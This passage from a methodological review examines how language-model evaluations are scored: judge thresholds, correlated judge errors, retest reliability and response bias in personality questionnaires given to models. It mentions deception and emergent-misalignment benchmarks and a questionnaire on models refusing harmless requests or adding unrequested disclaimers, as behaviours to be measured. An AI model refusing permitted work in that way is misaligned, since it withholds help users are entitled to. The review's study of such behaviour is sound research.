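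*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found an even stronger clustering of scores. The judge, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, could give any whole number from 0 to 100. Across 2,100 responses from one set of fine-tuned models, it gave only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the scores were either 20 or 30. Since 20 counted as misaligned and 30 didn't, the misalignment rate mostly measured how often the judge gave 20 rather than 30.

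With scores like these, a slight difference in how severely judges grade has a large effect on the misalignment rate. If another judge gave 20 instead of 30 to a tenth of the responses, the rate would rise by 10 percentage points, but the average alignment score would fall by only 1 point out of 100. Nadaf therefore used the average score rather than the rate as the main judged measure in the experiments with these models.

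An evaluator can also calculate a probability-weighted score. Suppose the judge's most likely score for a response is 30, with a probability of 0.5. If it gives 20 a probability of 0.4 and 40 a probability of 0.1, the weighted score is 27, and the response counts as misaligned. If the probabilities of 20 and 40 are swapped, the weighted score is 33, and the response doesn't count. Few weighted scores are exactly 30, so it hardly matters whether the threshold includes that value. For the model fine-tuned on legal data, the weighted rate was 32.71% whether or not it did. Weighting removes the ambiguity about ties but doesn't make 30 the right threshold.

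Weighted scores aren't always available. Nadaf's judge wrote its scores one digit at a time, so a method that used only the first token would have read 85 as 8. Many newer models also provide few token probabilities or none. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* excluded GPT-6 Astra and the whole GPT-5 series as judges for this reason, and used two older models instead.

That benchmark also offers evidence that thresholds matter less for rankings. Its researchers recalculated the results under 15 combinations of alignment and coherence thresholds. Among the eight models, only neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and all the swaps were among four models with similar scores. The scores were fairly stable too, typically varying by 3% to 12% of their average. The benchmark uses weighted scores and about 400 questions per behaviour, so it avoids much of the clustering that affected the other two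 studies. Its results don't show that a rate based on a few questions and unweighted scores would be equally stable.

### When judges agree but are wrong

Judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and measuring agreement among judges can't detect a mistake they all make. Suppose human experts would flag 100 of 1,000 transcripts as sycophantic, and two judges both flag those 100 plus the same 100 others in which the model was merely polite. The kappa between the judges is 1, but they flag 20% of transcripts instead of 10%, and each judge's kappa with the experts is only 0.62.

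The judges in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* showed a similar gap. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, but with human labels at only 0.59 and 0.60. The human-labelled sample had a larger share of difficult cases than the full data, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers reweighted the labels they had used to select the judges, so that the mix of cases matched the full data, agreement with humans fell from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.53 for GPT-4.1-mini. The reweighted figures are imprecise because they carry only about as much information as 35 equally weighted responses.

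Judges can also make the same mistake because they receive the same faulty information. *Position* examined DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, whose developers had reported 97.1% agreement with human graders. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model needed in order to know it was being asked to deceive. In one, a client asks the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation. The judge is told that the client never made the donation, but the tested model is not. Any judge or human grader who relies on this information could mark an innocent answer as deceptive.

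Comparing judges with human raters helps only if the raters are well chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference. They seem to have valued different things in a summary than the experts did. Evaluators who report that a judge agrees with humans should therefore say who the humans were and how they were chosen.

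### Does a panel of judges help?

A panel averages the scores of several judges or takes a vote, which makes the result less dependent on any one judge's severity or preferences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which panels of smaller judges from different companies reduced bias. But it also cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

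Correlated errors limit what a panel can do. If m judges are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, the panel is worth

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. The table shows what this does to the typical error of a panel's average, with the error of a single judge set to 1.

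| Judges | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.46 |

Using three judges achieves more than half of the possible improvement, and no number of judges can reduce the error below 0.46. Judges' errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, the difference was significant only when the analysis ignored these shared errors.

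Asking one judge for several votes helps even less when the judge repeats its mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from one MiniMax model therefore give only about as much information as 1.3 or 1.4 independent votes. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

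A panel of judges may not agree with humans more closely than its best member does. On the labels that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used to select its judges, Llama alone agreed with humans at a kappa of 0.74. Averaging its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.73, and counting a response as misaligned if either judge did so gave 0.66. However, an evaluator needs human labels to identify the best judge, which may differ between behaviours. In the paper's final check, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with humans more closely on hallucination and Llama did on hostility towards humans, although each comparison used only about 22 responses.

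A panel of judges is easiest to justify when the evaluator has few human labels and suspects that one judge favours models from its own family. Using two or three judges from different companies is then a reasonable precaution, and publishing each judge's scores separately shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge. If trusted labels are available, Hossain and colleagues recommend using them before grading new data to estimate each judge's accuracy, find mistakes the judges share and choose the voting rule.

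## If a model is tested twice, do its scores agree?

To measure test-retest reliability, an evaluator gives the same respondents the same test twice and checks whether their scores agree. In research on language models, the term refers to several different calculations, some of which can't show whether a test distinguishes one model from another.

### Correlation, agreement and spread

Suppose an evaluator tests four assorted models twice, then does the same with four variants fine-tuned from one base model. The scores in this example are invented.

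| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted models, first test | 22 | 38 | 58 | 82 |
| Assorted models, second test | 22 | 38 | 62 | 78 |
| Variants, first test | 50 | 47 | 49 | 54 |
| Variants, second test | 50 | 47 | 53 | 50 |

In each group, two models get the same score twice, one rises by 4 points and one falls by 4. A paper that reported only the spread of each model's repeated scores would describe both groups identically. But the retest correlation, which is the correlation across models between first and second scores, is 0.99 for the assorted models and 0.28 for the variants. The assorted models keep the same order, while the top-scoring variant changes from Model 4 to Model 3.

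Many papers call a small spread "reliability", but it shows only the size of the error in points.

A correlation ignores any shift that all the models share. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement counts such a shift as error:

ICC = M ÷ (M + O + E)

Here M is the variance between models, O is the variance between occasions and E is the remaining error variance. If every score in the table had been 10 points higher on the second test, the correlations would still be 0.99 for the assorted models and 0.28 for the variants, but the ICCs would be 0.92 and 0.04. The correlation is enough for ranking models, but the ICC is better for comparing scores with a fixed limit.

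### Retests of many models

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, with each item in a separate request at temperature 1. Three items appeared twice with the same prompt. The models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of the 139 valid pairs, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When the researchers averaged each model's answers to these 35 items separately for each appearance, the correlation between the two averages was 0.915, because averaging over items cancels much of the random variation.

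People are also inconsistent on single items. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered 49 items twice, typically about four weeks apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.61. The comparison with models is rough because the items were different and the people had about a month to change their minds.

Some retest coefficients are calculated within a single model and don't compare models. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023, later revised to add models from 2024) tested seven models twice, five days apart. It calculated an ICC across the items of each scale, separately for each model. On the five scales of a Big Five questionnaire, Llama 3 had ICCs of 0.83 to 0.96, while GPT-4 had ICCs near zero on four scales and 0.54 on the fifth.

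An ICC of this kind shows whether a model gives its high and low answers to the same items both times. The model's average score could stay the same even if its answers to individual items changed. The coefficient fails when a model gives every item the same answer, as GPT-3 and Mixtral did on one scale, because there is no variance between items. The estimates are also imprecise because each Big Five scale has only 12 items. For example, the 95% interval around one of GPT-4's ICCs of zero runs from −0.55 to 0.55.

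### Are people more consistent than models?

*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models' personality scores are much less stable than people's. Sixty people completed seven questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. Two were Chinese versions of the Big Five Inventory-2 and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, and the other five were reworded versions of these. The correlations between people's first and second scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. Four models completed each questionnaire 100 times, and the variance of a model's scores ranged from 0.97 to 14.62.

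The conclusion doesn't follow, because a correlation and a variance have no common scale. We can't tell from a correlation of 0.90 how many points people's scores moved, or from a variance of 5 whether the test can distinguish two models. The researchers also say that the variance for individual people approached zero, which is hard to reconcile with their correlations, since every correlation would have been 1 if nobody's score had changed.

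The published averages and variances are enough to calculate a comparable figure for the models. For agreeableness, the variance between the four models' averages is 109, and the variance between runs of one model averages 5.5. The correlation between two single runs should therefore be about 109 ÷ (109 + 5.5), or 0.95. The table gives this correlation for all five traits on the original Big Five questionnaire.

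| Trait | 60 people, two weeks apart | Four models, expected between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The models were at least as reliable as the people on four of the five traits. This doesn't prove that models are more reliable, since four models are far too few and these four were very different. The two small models, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged about 34 on neuroticism, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o averaged 18.35 and 18.42. The test easily separates the small models from the large ones, but it can't separate DeepSeek from GPT-4o.

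The other way to compare the groups is to estimate people's error in points. The error variance is the variance of their scores multiplied by 1 minus the retest correlation. In the human norms cited in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, agreeableness has a standard deviation of 0.7 on a five-point scale, which is 8.4 points on a 12-item total. With a retest correlation of 0.76, the error variance is about 17. The four models' variances for agreeableness ranged from 1.7 to 9.3. By this estimate, DeepSeek and GPT-4o have less error than people on all five traits, and Llama has more only on neuroticism.

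These estimates are rough because the norms come from other people and an older questionnaire. The two weeks between tests also gave people time to change, while the models had no comparable interval. Still, the data don't support the claim that models are less consistent than people when they answer the same questions again.

### Do assigned personas last?

Researchers who use models to simulate people need the simulated person to stay the same between conversations and within each one. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of stability in *Stable Personas*. They instructed seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to play a character with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and also tested them with no persona.

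The first experiment had 3,473 conversations. In each, the model described a working day and then completed a 12-item questionnaire about its own symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models rated the description using the observer version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona instructions. The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each, and the researchers took both measurements at turns 6, 12 and 18.

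| Persona | Average self-report | Average observer rating | Change in observer rating, turn 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 | −2.4 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 | −3.5 |

Self-reports from the low and high personas varied little between conversations, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.6 points. The moderate persona's self-reports varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, partly because this figure pools different models and prompts. Claude's self-reports for that persona had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 4.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

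During the long conversations, the average self-report for each of the three personas changed by no more than 0.2 points, while observer ratings of the moderate and high personas fell. The persona instructions probably explain the steady self-reports, since a model can answer the questionnaire from them regardless of how it has behaved. The fall in observer ratings suggests that the models acted out their personas less strongly over time. But the judges also agreed less in later turns, with an ICC of 0.83 at turn 6 and 0.69 at turn 18, and a neutral conversation may offer fewer chances to show symptoms as it continues.

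The gap between the two measures was largest without a persona, when the models reported moderate symptoms but the judges saw almost none in their writing. An evaluator who relied on self-reports alone would get a fairly repeatable score that doesn't match how the model writes.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) could also check accuracy in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, because their personas came from five published patient cases with known questionnaire scores. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played each patient 50 times under each of three versions of the case description. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same answer. In a second experiment with a longer dialogue, the initial scores correlated at 0.98 with those from the first experiment, across 20 combinations of model and patient. Within the dialogue,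 scores drifted upwards in four of the five models tested, but by no more than 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

Despite this consistency, the scores were much too severe. The patient with the mildest case had a real score of 2.64, but the models' averages ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. The models also ranked the patients incorrectly, and their rank correlation with the real scores was 0.60 for five models and zero for the sixth. The retest correlation of 0.98 does not reflect either problem, because the models made the same mistakes in both experiments.

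*Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports retest ICCs of 0.85 to 0.96 for a platform that simulates elderly people and those around them. Like other reliability figures from persona prompts, these support using the platform to play distinct characters, but they don't support ranking the underlying models.

### What does "later" mean for a model?

Psychologists wait between two tests so that people can forget their earlier answers, but a person's mood or character may change in that time. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed unless somebody replaces them. If the software is also unchanged and the model starts a new conversation with no memory of the first test, the second test is a new random draw from the same distribution, whether it comes two seconds or two weeks later.

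For this reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, avoids the term "test-retest". Only the random draw differed between its repeated administrations, so it calls their average correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 "generative stability". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* makes a similar distinction for its correlations of at least 0.965 between runs.

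The time between tests matters only because something else may change in the meantime. The provider may replace the model behind a name, edit a hidden system prompt, switch on memory of earlier chats or update the server software. An evaluator can separate the effects of these changes from random variation between runs by recording the exact version and running the test several times on each date. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the mean scores on two dates, with ten runs each, has a standard error of √(2 × 4 ÷ 10), or about 0.9 points. A change of 4 points would then be hard to attribute to random variation.

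The best-known check on version changes, now mainly of historical interest, is *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales*. It tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on a Big Five questionnaire every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, which covered two versions of the model. The researchers found no significant change in the average scores and took this as evidence of high test-retest reliability. In their survey of the field, *Humanizing LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe the check as using correlation coefficients, but it compared averages, and a correlation across models would have required more than one model. The non-significant result shows only that any change was too small for the test to detect, so the two versions may still have differed.

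More recent evidence is indirect. Shao and colleagues' two rounds of testing can't isolate the effect of an update, because the instructions changed as well. Plisiecki and colleagues found large differences between models with similar names, though these were separate products rather than successive versions of one product. They scored their 50 models on the main pattern that distinguished them across the 45 questionnaires, and the scores ranged from −10.3 to 8.1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5.

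### Retests of safety evaluations

Safety evaluators can repeat a test many times without learning its retest reliability. Larsen's flip rates show how often a model's response to a harmful request changes, and the error bars in Bloom show how much a model's rate varies between suites of scenarios. Neither measure shows whether the test would rank a group of models the same way twice. Bodroža and colleagues made a similar criticism of early personality research, in which two studies repeated their tests and reported small standard deviations but no retest coefficient.

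Developers may already have the data to calculate a reliability coefficient. Bloom's three suites per model, for example, would be enough to calculate an ICC across the 16 models for every behaviour. Like Bloom's error bars, this coefficient would cover some of the variation between scenarios, so it would be more useful for choosing between models than one calculated from three reruns of identical prompts.

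### Why the same prompt twice is an easy test

When both tests use the same prompt, any effect of its wording on a particular model appears in both scores, and the retest correlation includes it as if it were a real difference between models. The correlation therefore overstates how well the scores would agree across prompts.

*Stable Personas* presented each persona in three formats with the same meaning: a description in words, a set of ratings and a paraphrase. Format accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in self-reports, but this figure understates how much format can matter. The low and high personas were so far apart that almost any other effect would look small beside them. The formats also had opposite effects on different personas, which partly cancelled out. For the moderate persona, the average self-report was 21.1 with the description, 19.3 with the paraphrase and 15.1 with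 the ratings. The differences between these averages account for about 40% of the variance within that persona.

Larger changes to the prompt can have larger effects. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with people, GPT-4o averaged 55.1 on conscientiousness with the original questionnaire and 48.7 with a sentence-completion version. The standard deviations across runs were only 1.2 and 1.9 points, respectively. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found very little variation when they repeated a personality test under neutral conditions. But when they told AutoGen, an agent framework running GPT-4o-mini, that it was in a particular place, such as a bar or a workplace, its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the settings, on a scale that goes up to 60. Retesting with an identical prompt would not have revealed any of these differences, which don't count as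 random error.

An evaluator who wants scores to hold across equivalent prompts should use a different prompt for the second test. The correlation of 0.915 in Plisiecki and colleagues' study comes closer to such a test than most, because the 35 repeated items appeared with the instructions of two different questionnaires.

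## What does high internal consistency show?

Internal consistency measures how strongly the items of a scale vary together across respondents, so it needs only one round of answers, whereas a retest needs two. If the models that agree with "I worry about things" also tend to agree with the other neuroticism items, the scale is internally consistent. Psychologists usually take this as a sign that the items measure the same trait. With language models, the items can also vary together because some models choose higher numbers than others whatever the item says.

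### Alpha, split-half reliability and omega

The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. Let k be the number of items and r the average correlation between two items, after scorers have flipped the answers to the reverse-keyed ones. If the items have equal variances,

α = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For ten items with an average correlation of 0.30, alpha is 3 ÷ 3.7, or 0.81. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.70.

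Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items, even when the items have little in common. If the average correlation between items is 0.10, alpha is 0.53 for 10 items and 0.87 for 60. Models don't get tired, so evaluators can give them very long tests. Each scale in Lee and colleagues' TRAIT test has 1,000 items, and at that length an average correlation of only 0.01 gives an alpha of 0.91.

To calculate split-half reliability, an evaluator divides the items into two halves, such as the odd- and even-numbered items, scores each half and correlates the two scores across respondents. Each half is noisier than the full test because it has fewer items, so the evaluator then adjusts the correlation upward. A correlation of 0.80 between the halves becomes 0.89 for the full test.

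McDonald's omega assumes that all the items reflect one common factor, though some may reflect it more strongly than others. It estimates how much of the variance in the total score comes from that factor. Alpha makes the stricter assumption that every item reflects the factor equally.

All three coefficients rise with anything that makes the items vary together, so none of them shows what the items have in common.

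### Consistent answers from personas

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), an early study now mainly of historical interest, reported very high consistency. The researchers gave 18 models the 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues later used. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the answer scale, and counted each of the 1,250 resulting prompts as one respondent. They calculated alpha separately for each model.

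PaLM 62B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had alphas ranging from −0.55 to 0.67 across the five traits. Two instruction-tuned models of the same size averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on the study's reliability measures. Reliability also rose with size among instruction-tuned models, but not among models without instruction tuning. In the Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat families, it went from acceptable in the smallest models to excellent in the largest.

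Response bias probably doesn't explain the high alpha values. Between 40% and 60% of the items in each scale are reverse-keyed, so alpha would have fallen if some prompts had led models to choose higher numbers regardless of the item. The larger tuned models evidently answered consistently under each prompt. But these values, like other figures from persona prompts, can't show whether the inventory distinguishes one model from another.

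High alpha doesn't show that simulated respondents answer like people, either. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B 1,300 Korean personas and asked each one 14 questions about digital skills, such as whether they could send a file without help. The personas matched the adult population on age, education, region and sex. Alpha was about 0.94, but the personas chose the lowest answer, "not at all", in only 0.2% to 0.3% of their responses. In a national survey of 6,245 adults, people chose it in 21.5% of their responses about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices.

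The gap was widest among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education. Of these, 86.3% answered "not at all" to every computer question, but none of the matching personas did. A test developer who relied on the personas would have merged the two lowest answers and added only harder questions, although the human data showed a need for easier ones too. Changing the instructions, reversing the answer options and adding details about each person's access to technology did not solve the problem.

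### How reverse-keyed items separate trait from bias

The respondents in the study by Meyer and colleagues were 56 different models, so the results do concern differences between models. The researchers described each answer with a simple equation. On a scale with midpoint m,

answer = m + s × (θ − m) + b + e

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, b is its response bias and e is random noise. The sign s is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. A neurotic respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent with a bias towards high numbers will tend to agree with both.

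Suppose a model averages 3.3 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 4.3 on the reverse-keyed ones, before any flipping, on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean of the two averages is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint of 3, so the bias is 0.8. Half the difference between them is −0.5, and adding that to the midpoint gives a trait level of 2.5. An evaluator who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model's neuroticism at 3.3, and one who used only the reverse-keyed items would score it at 6 − 4.3, or 1.7. A test developer could therefore make the same model look slightly anxious or very calm by choosing which items to include.

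The equation also predicts how respondents' averages on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items will correlate. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the correlation will be negative, because those with high averages on the forward-keyed items will have low averages on the reverse-keyed ones. It will be positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both averages in the same direction. The table shows these correlations, again before the reverse-keyed answers are flipped.

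| Trait | 20,993 people | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number in answer to all 300 items.

With enough items for the noise to average out, bias makes up (1 + correlation) ÷ 2 of the combined variance of trait and bias. For neuroticism, that share is 9% among people and 84% among models. Across the five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

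Models sometimes misread negated sentences, and many reverse-keyed items contain a negation. But when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without negations, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the bias isn't simply a habit of agreeing with the user either.

Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the relationship between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models, were less biased. Their typical bias was no larger than an individual person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open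 models. Most of the 56 models were open, and many of those were small, so the range of 81% to 90% probably overstates the role of bias among leading commercial models.

### The same ten items with different keying

In an invented example of how bias affects alpha, a scale has ten items. Across models, the trait has a variance of 0.05 and the bias has a variance of 0.50. Each item adds independent noise with a variance of 0.50, so the total variance of an item is 1.05.

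If all ten items are forward-keyed, any two of them share both the trait and the bias. Their covariance is 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, and their correlation is 0.55 ÷ 1.05 = 0.52, which gives an alpha of 0.92.

Now suppose that five of the ten items are reverse-keyed and the evaluator flips the answers to them. The trait then affects all ten scores in the same direction, but the bias affects the five flipped scores in the opposite direction from the other five. Two items with the same keying still have a covariance of 0.55, while two with opposite keying have a covariance of 0.05 − 0.50, or −0.45. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so the average covariance is just below zero and alpha is −0.06.

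| | Ten forward-keyed items | Five forward-keyed, five reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.92 | −0.06 |
| Variance of the average score | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Share of that variance from the trait | 8% | 50% |

The forward-keyed scale has an excellent alpha, but only 8% of the variance in its scores comes from the trait. The balanced scale measures the trait much better despite its very low alpha, because the bias cancels when the evaluator averages the ten items. Alpha doesn't reflect this improvement because it is calculated from correlations between single items, where the bias is still present.

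The evaluator can correct for this by averaging each forward-keyed item with a reverse-keyed one and calculating alpha from the five pairs. The bias cancels within each pair, and alpha is 0.50, the same as the trait's share of the variance. This works only if the bias affects all the items about equally.

### What happened across 29 instruments

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used 29 instruments, each measuring one trait. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can also have reverse-keyed items. If the risky lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, a model that consistently chooses the risky lottery will switch letters, while one with a bias toward the letter B will keep choosing B.

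Across the instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items (95% interval −0.98 to −0.90). Where all or nearly all the items ran in one direction, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one of the tasks. Human consistency also fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, but much less steeply (correlation −0.41). The models' correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 when the researchers varied how they collected the answers, for example by reading token probabilities or reversing the answer scale.

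The results are strong evidence that high alpha on a one-directional scale is weak evidence about a model's traits. They don't show that scores from balanced scales are worthless, although Meyer and colleagues describe reliability as vanishing on such scales. By their equation, the bias largely cancels in a balanced score. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so flipping the reverse-keyed answers leaves only a tenth of a model's bias in its score. The variance of the bias between models was about five times the trait's in the raw answers, but would be only about a twentieth of the trait's in the final score. The figure of 81% to 90% therefore applies to the raw answers, not the properly scored scale.

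Cancelling the bias doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. A model that answers 4 to everything scores close to the midpoint on a balanced scale, just like a moderately neurotic model that responds to the content of each item. Balanced keying also can't remove a tendency to give the most socially acceptable answer. A model that has learned to describe itself as calm will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", as a calm respondent would.

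Writing good reverse-keyed items takes work, so Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items instead. They haven't tested this. Reversing the scale for every item at once did not help.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Juan Manuel Contreras tried to avoid the problems of human questionnaires in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He gave 25 models 240 of these items on a five-point agreement scale, with 30 runs of each item at temperature 1. He then used factor analysis, which groups items that rise and fall together, to select 100 items in five scales:

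- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: caution about ambiguous requests, including refusing them.
- Boldness: giving original and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity: adding introductions, disclaimers and offers of further help.

Alpha was at least 0.93 on every scale. Split-half reliability ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. Omega was available for three of the scales and ranged from 0.94 to 0.95.

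Item selection raises these figures. Contreras kept items because they varied together across the 25 models, then calculated alpha for the same 25 models. He recalculated it using only the 15 runs not used in the selection and got nearly identical values, so the result doesn't depend on the random draw. Other models might still answer less consistently.

Alpha also depended on the choice of respondents. When Contreras treated the 30 runs of one model as the respondents, most alphas were close to zero and many were negative, as we should expect when all respondents share one true score.

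To see whether the scores predicted behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of three judge models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. No judge rated models from its own company. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Alpha | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge ratings | Human and judge ratings |
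|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain most of the low correlations. After Contreras corrected for measurement error in both the self-reports and the human ratings, four of the five correlations between them were still between −0.18 and 0.26. Only the correlation for Verbosity rose substantially, to 0.71. Even for Verbosity, a model's self-report correlated only 0.12 with the number of words it wrote. With only 25 models, the individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Verbosity before correction runs from −0.18 to 0.70, while the interval for the average over all five scales is narrower, from −0.07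 to 0.18.

On Responsiveness, self-report agreed much better with the judge models than with people. An evaluator who checked the scale only against the judge models would have thought it reasonably valid. The length, formatting and enthusiasm of the responses did not explain the difference, but the judges and the tested models may have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

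The evidence for this difference is weak, though. With a p-value of 0.042, it would not be significant after correcting for the five scales tested. The judges also rated more than eight times as many responses as the human raters did, so chance probably had less effect on their averages, and this alone could raise their correlation with self-report.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Contreras's high alphas do not contradict the finding that consistency disappears on balanced scales, because his final scales are not balanced. He wrote about half of his items as reverse-keyed, but his list of the 100 retained items shows that all the items within each scale are scored in the same direction. Agreement always lowers the score for Responsiveness and Deference, and always raises it for the other three scales.

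The Responsiveness scale shows how this happened. One item begins "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated", and another begins "I exercise my own judgment about what a user needs". Contreras wrote them as opposites, but models that agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other, so agreement with either lowers the Responsiveness score. Response bias would produce this correlation. If the models had differed mainly in how independently they act, those that agreed more with one item would have tended to agree less with the other.

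The correlations between scales provide some further evidence of a general tendency to agree. When each scale is scored by agreement with its items, the three strongest correlations are all positive (0.43, 0.63 and 0.64), as such a tendency would predict. The other seven are weak, so a single tendency can't explain all five scales. For example, some models may readily accept flattering statements, while others readily admit to adding disclaimers.

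Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated alpha, but he did not correct for this. He reports that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within a scale differ by no more than 0.22 points on average. This doesn't rule out bias, because the average gap can be small when some models lean towards agreement and others lean away from it, as Meyer and colleagues found. The published data would allow a better check, which is to subtract each model's average agreement over all 240 items, about half of which are reverse-keyed, and recalculate alpha.

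Given the work of Meyer and colleagues, the alphas of 0.93 to 0.97 are therefore what we would expect from one-directional scales. Contreras found the same effect when he gave his 25 models the Big Five Inventory, a standard human questionnaire. Alpha for extraversion was 0.17 with all the items and 0.93 with only the forward-keyed ones.

The results for the other four Big Five scales are harder to reconcile. Their alphas were between 0.63 and 0.80 with the reverse-keyed items included. That inventory has a smaller share of reverse-keyed items (16 of 44), which makes alpha less sensitive to bias. The 25 models were mostly much larger than the open models in the other study, and real differences in how they describe themselves may have outweighed the bias on some scales. The studies agree that keying can create a high alpha, but they don't establish how much bias remains in the best current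 models.

### Is the fault in the questions or in the models?

Meyer and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Human questionnaires may be unsuitable for language models, because many items, such as "I like to go to parties", apply only to someone with a body or a social life. Or the models may have no stable traits for any questionnaire to measure.
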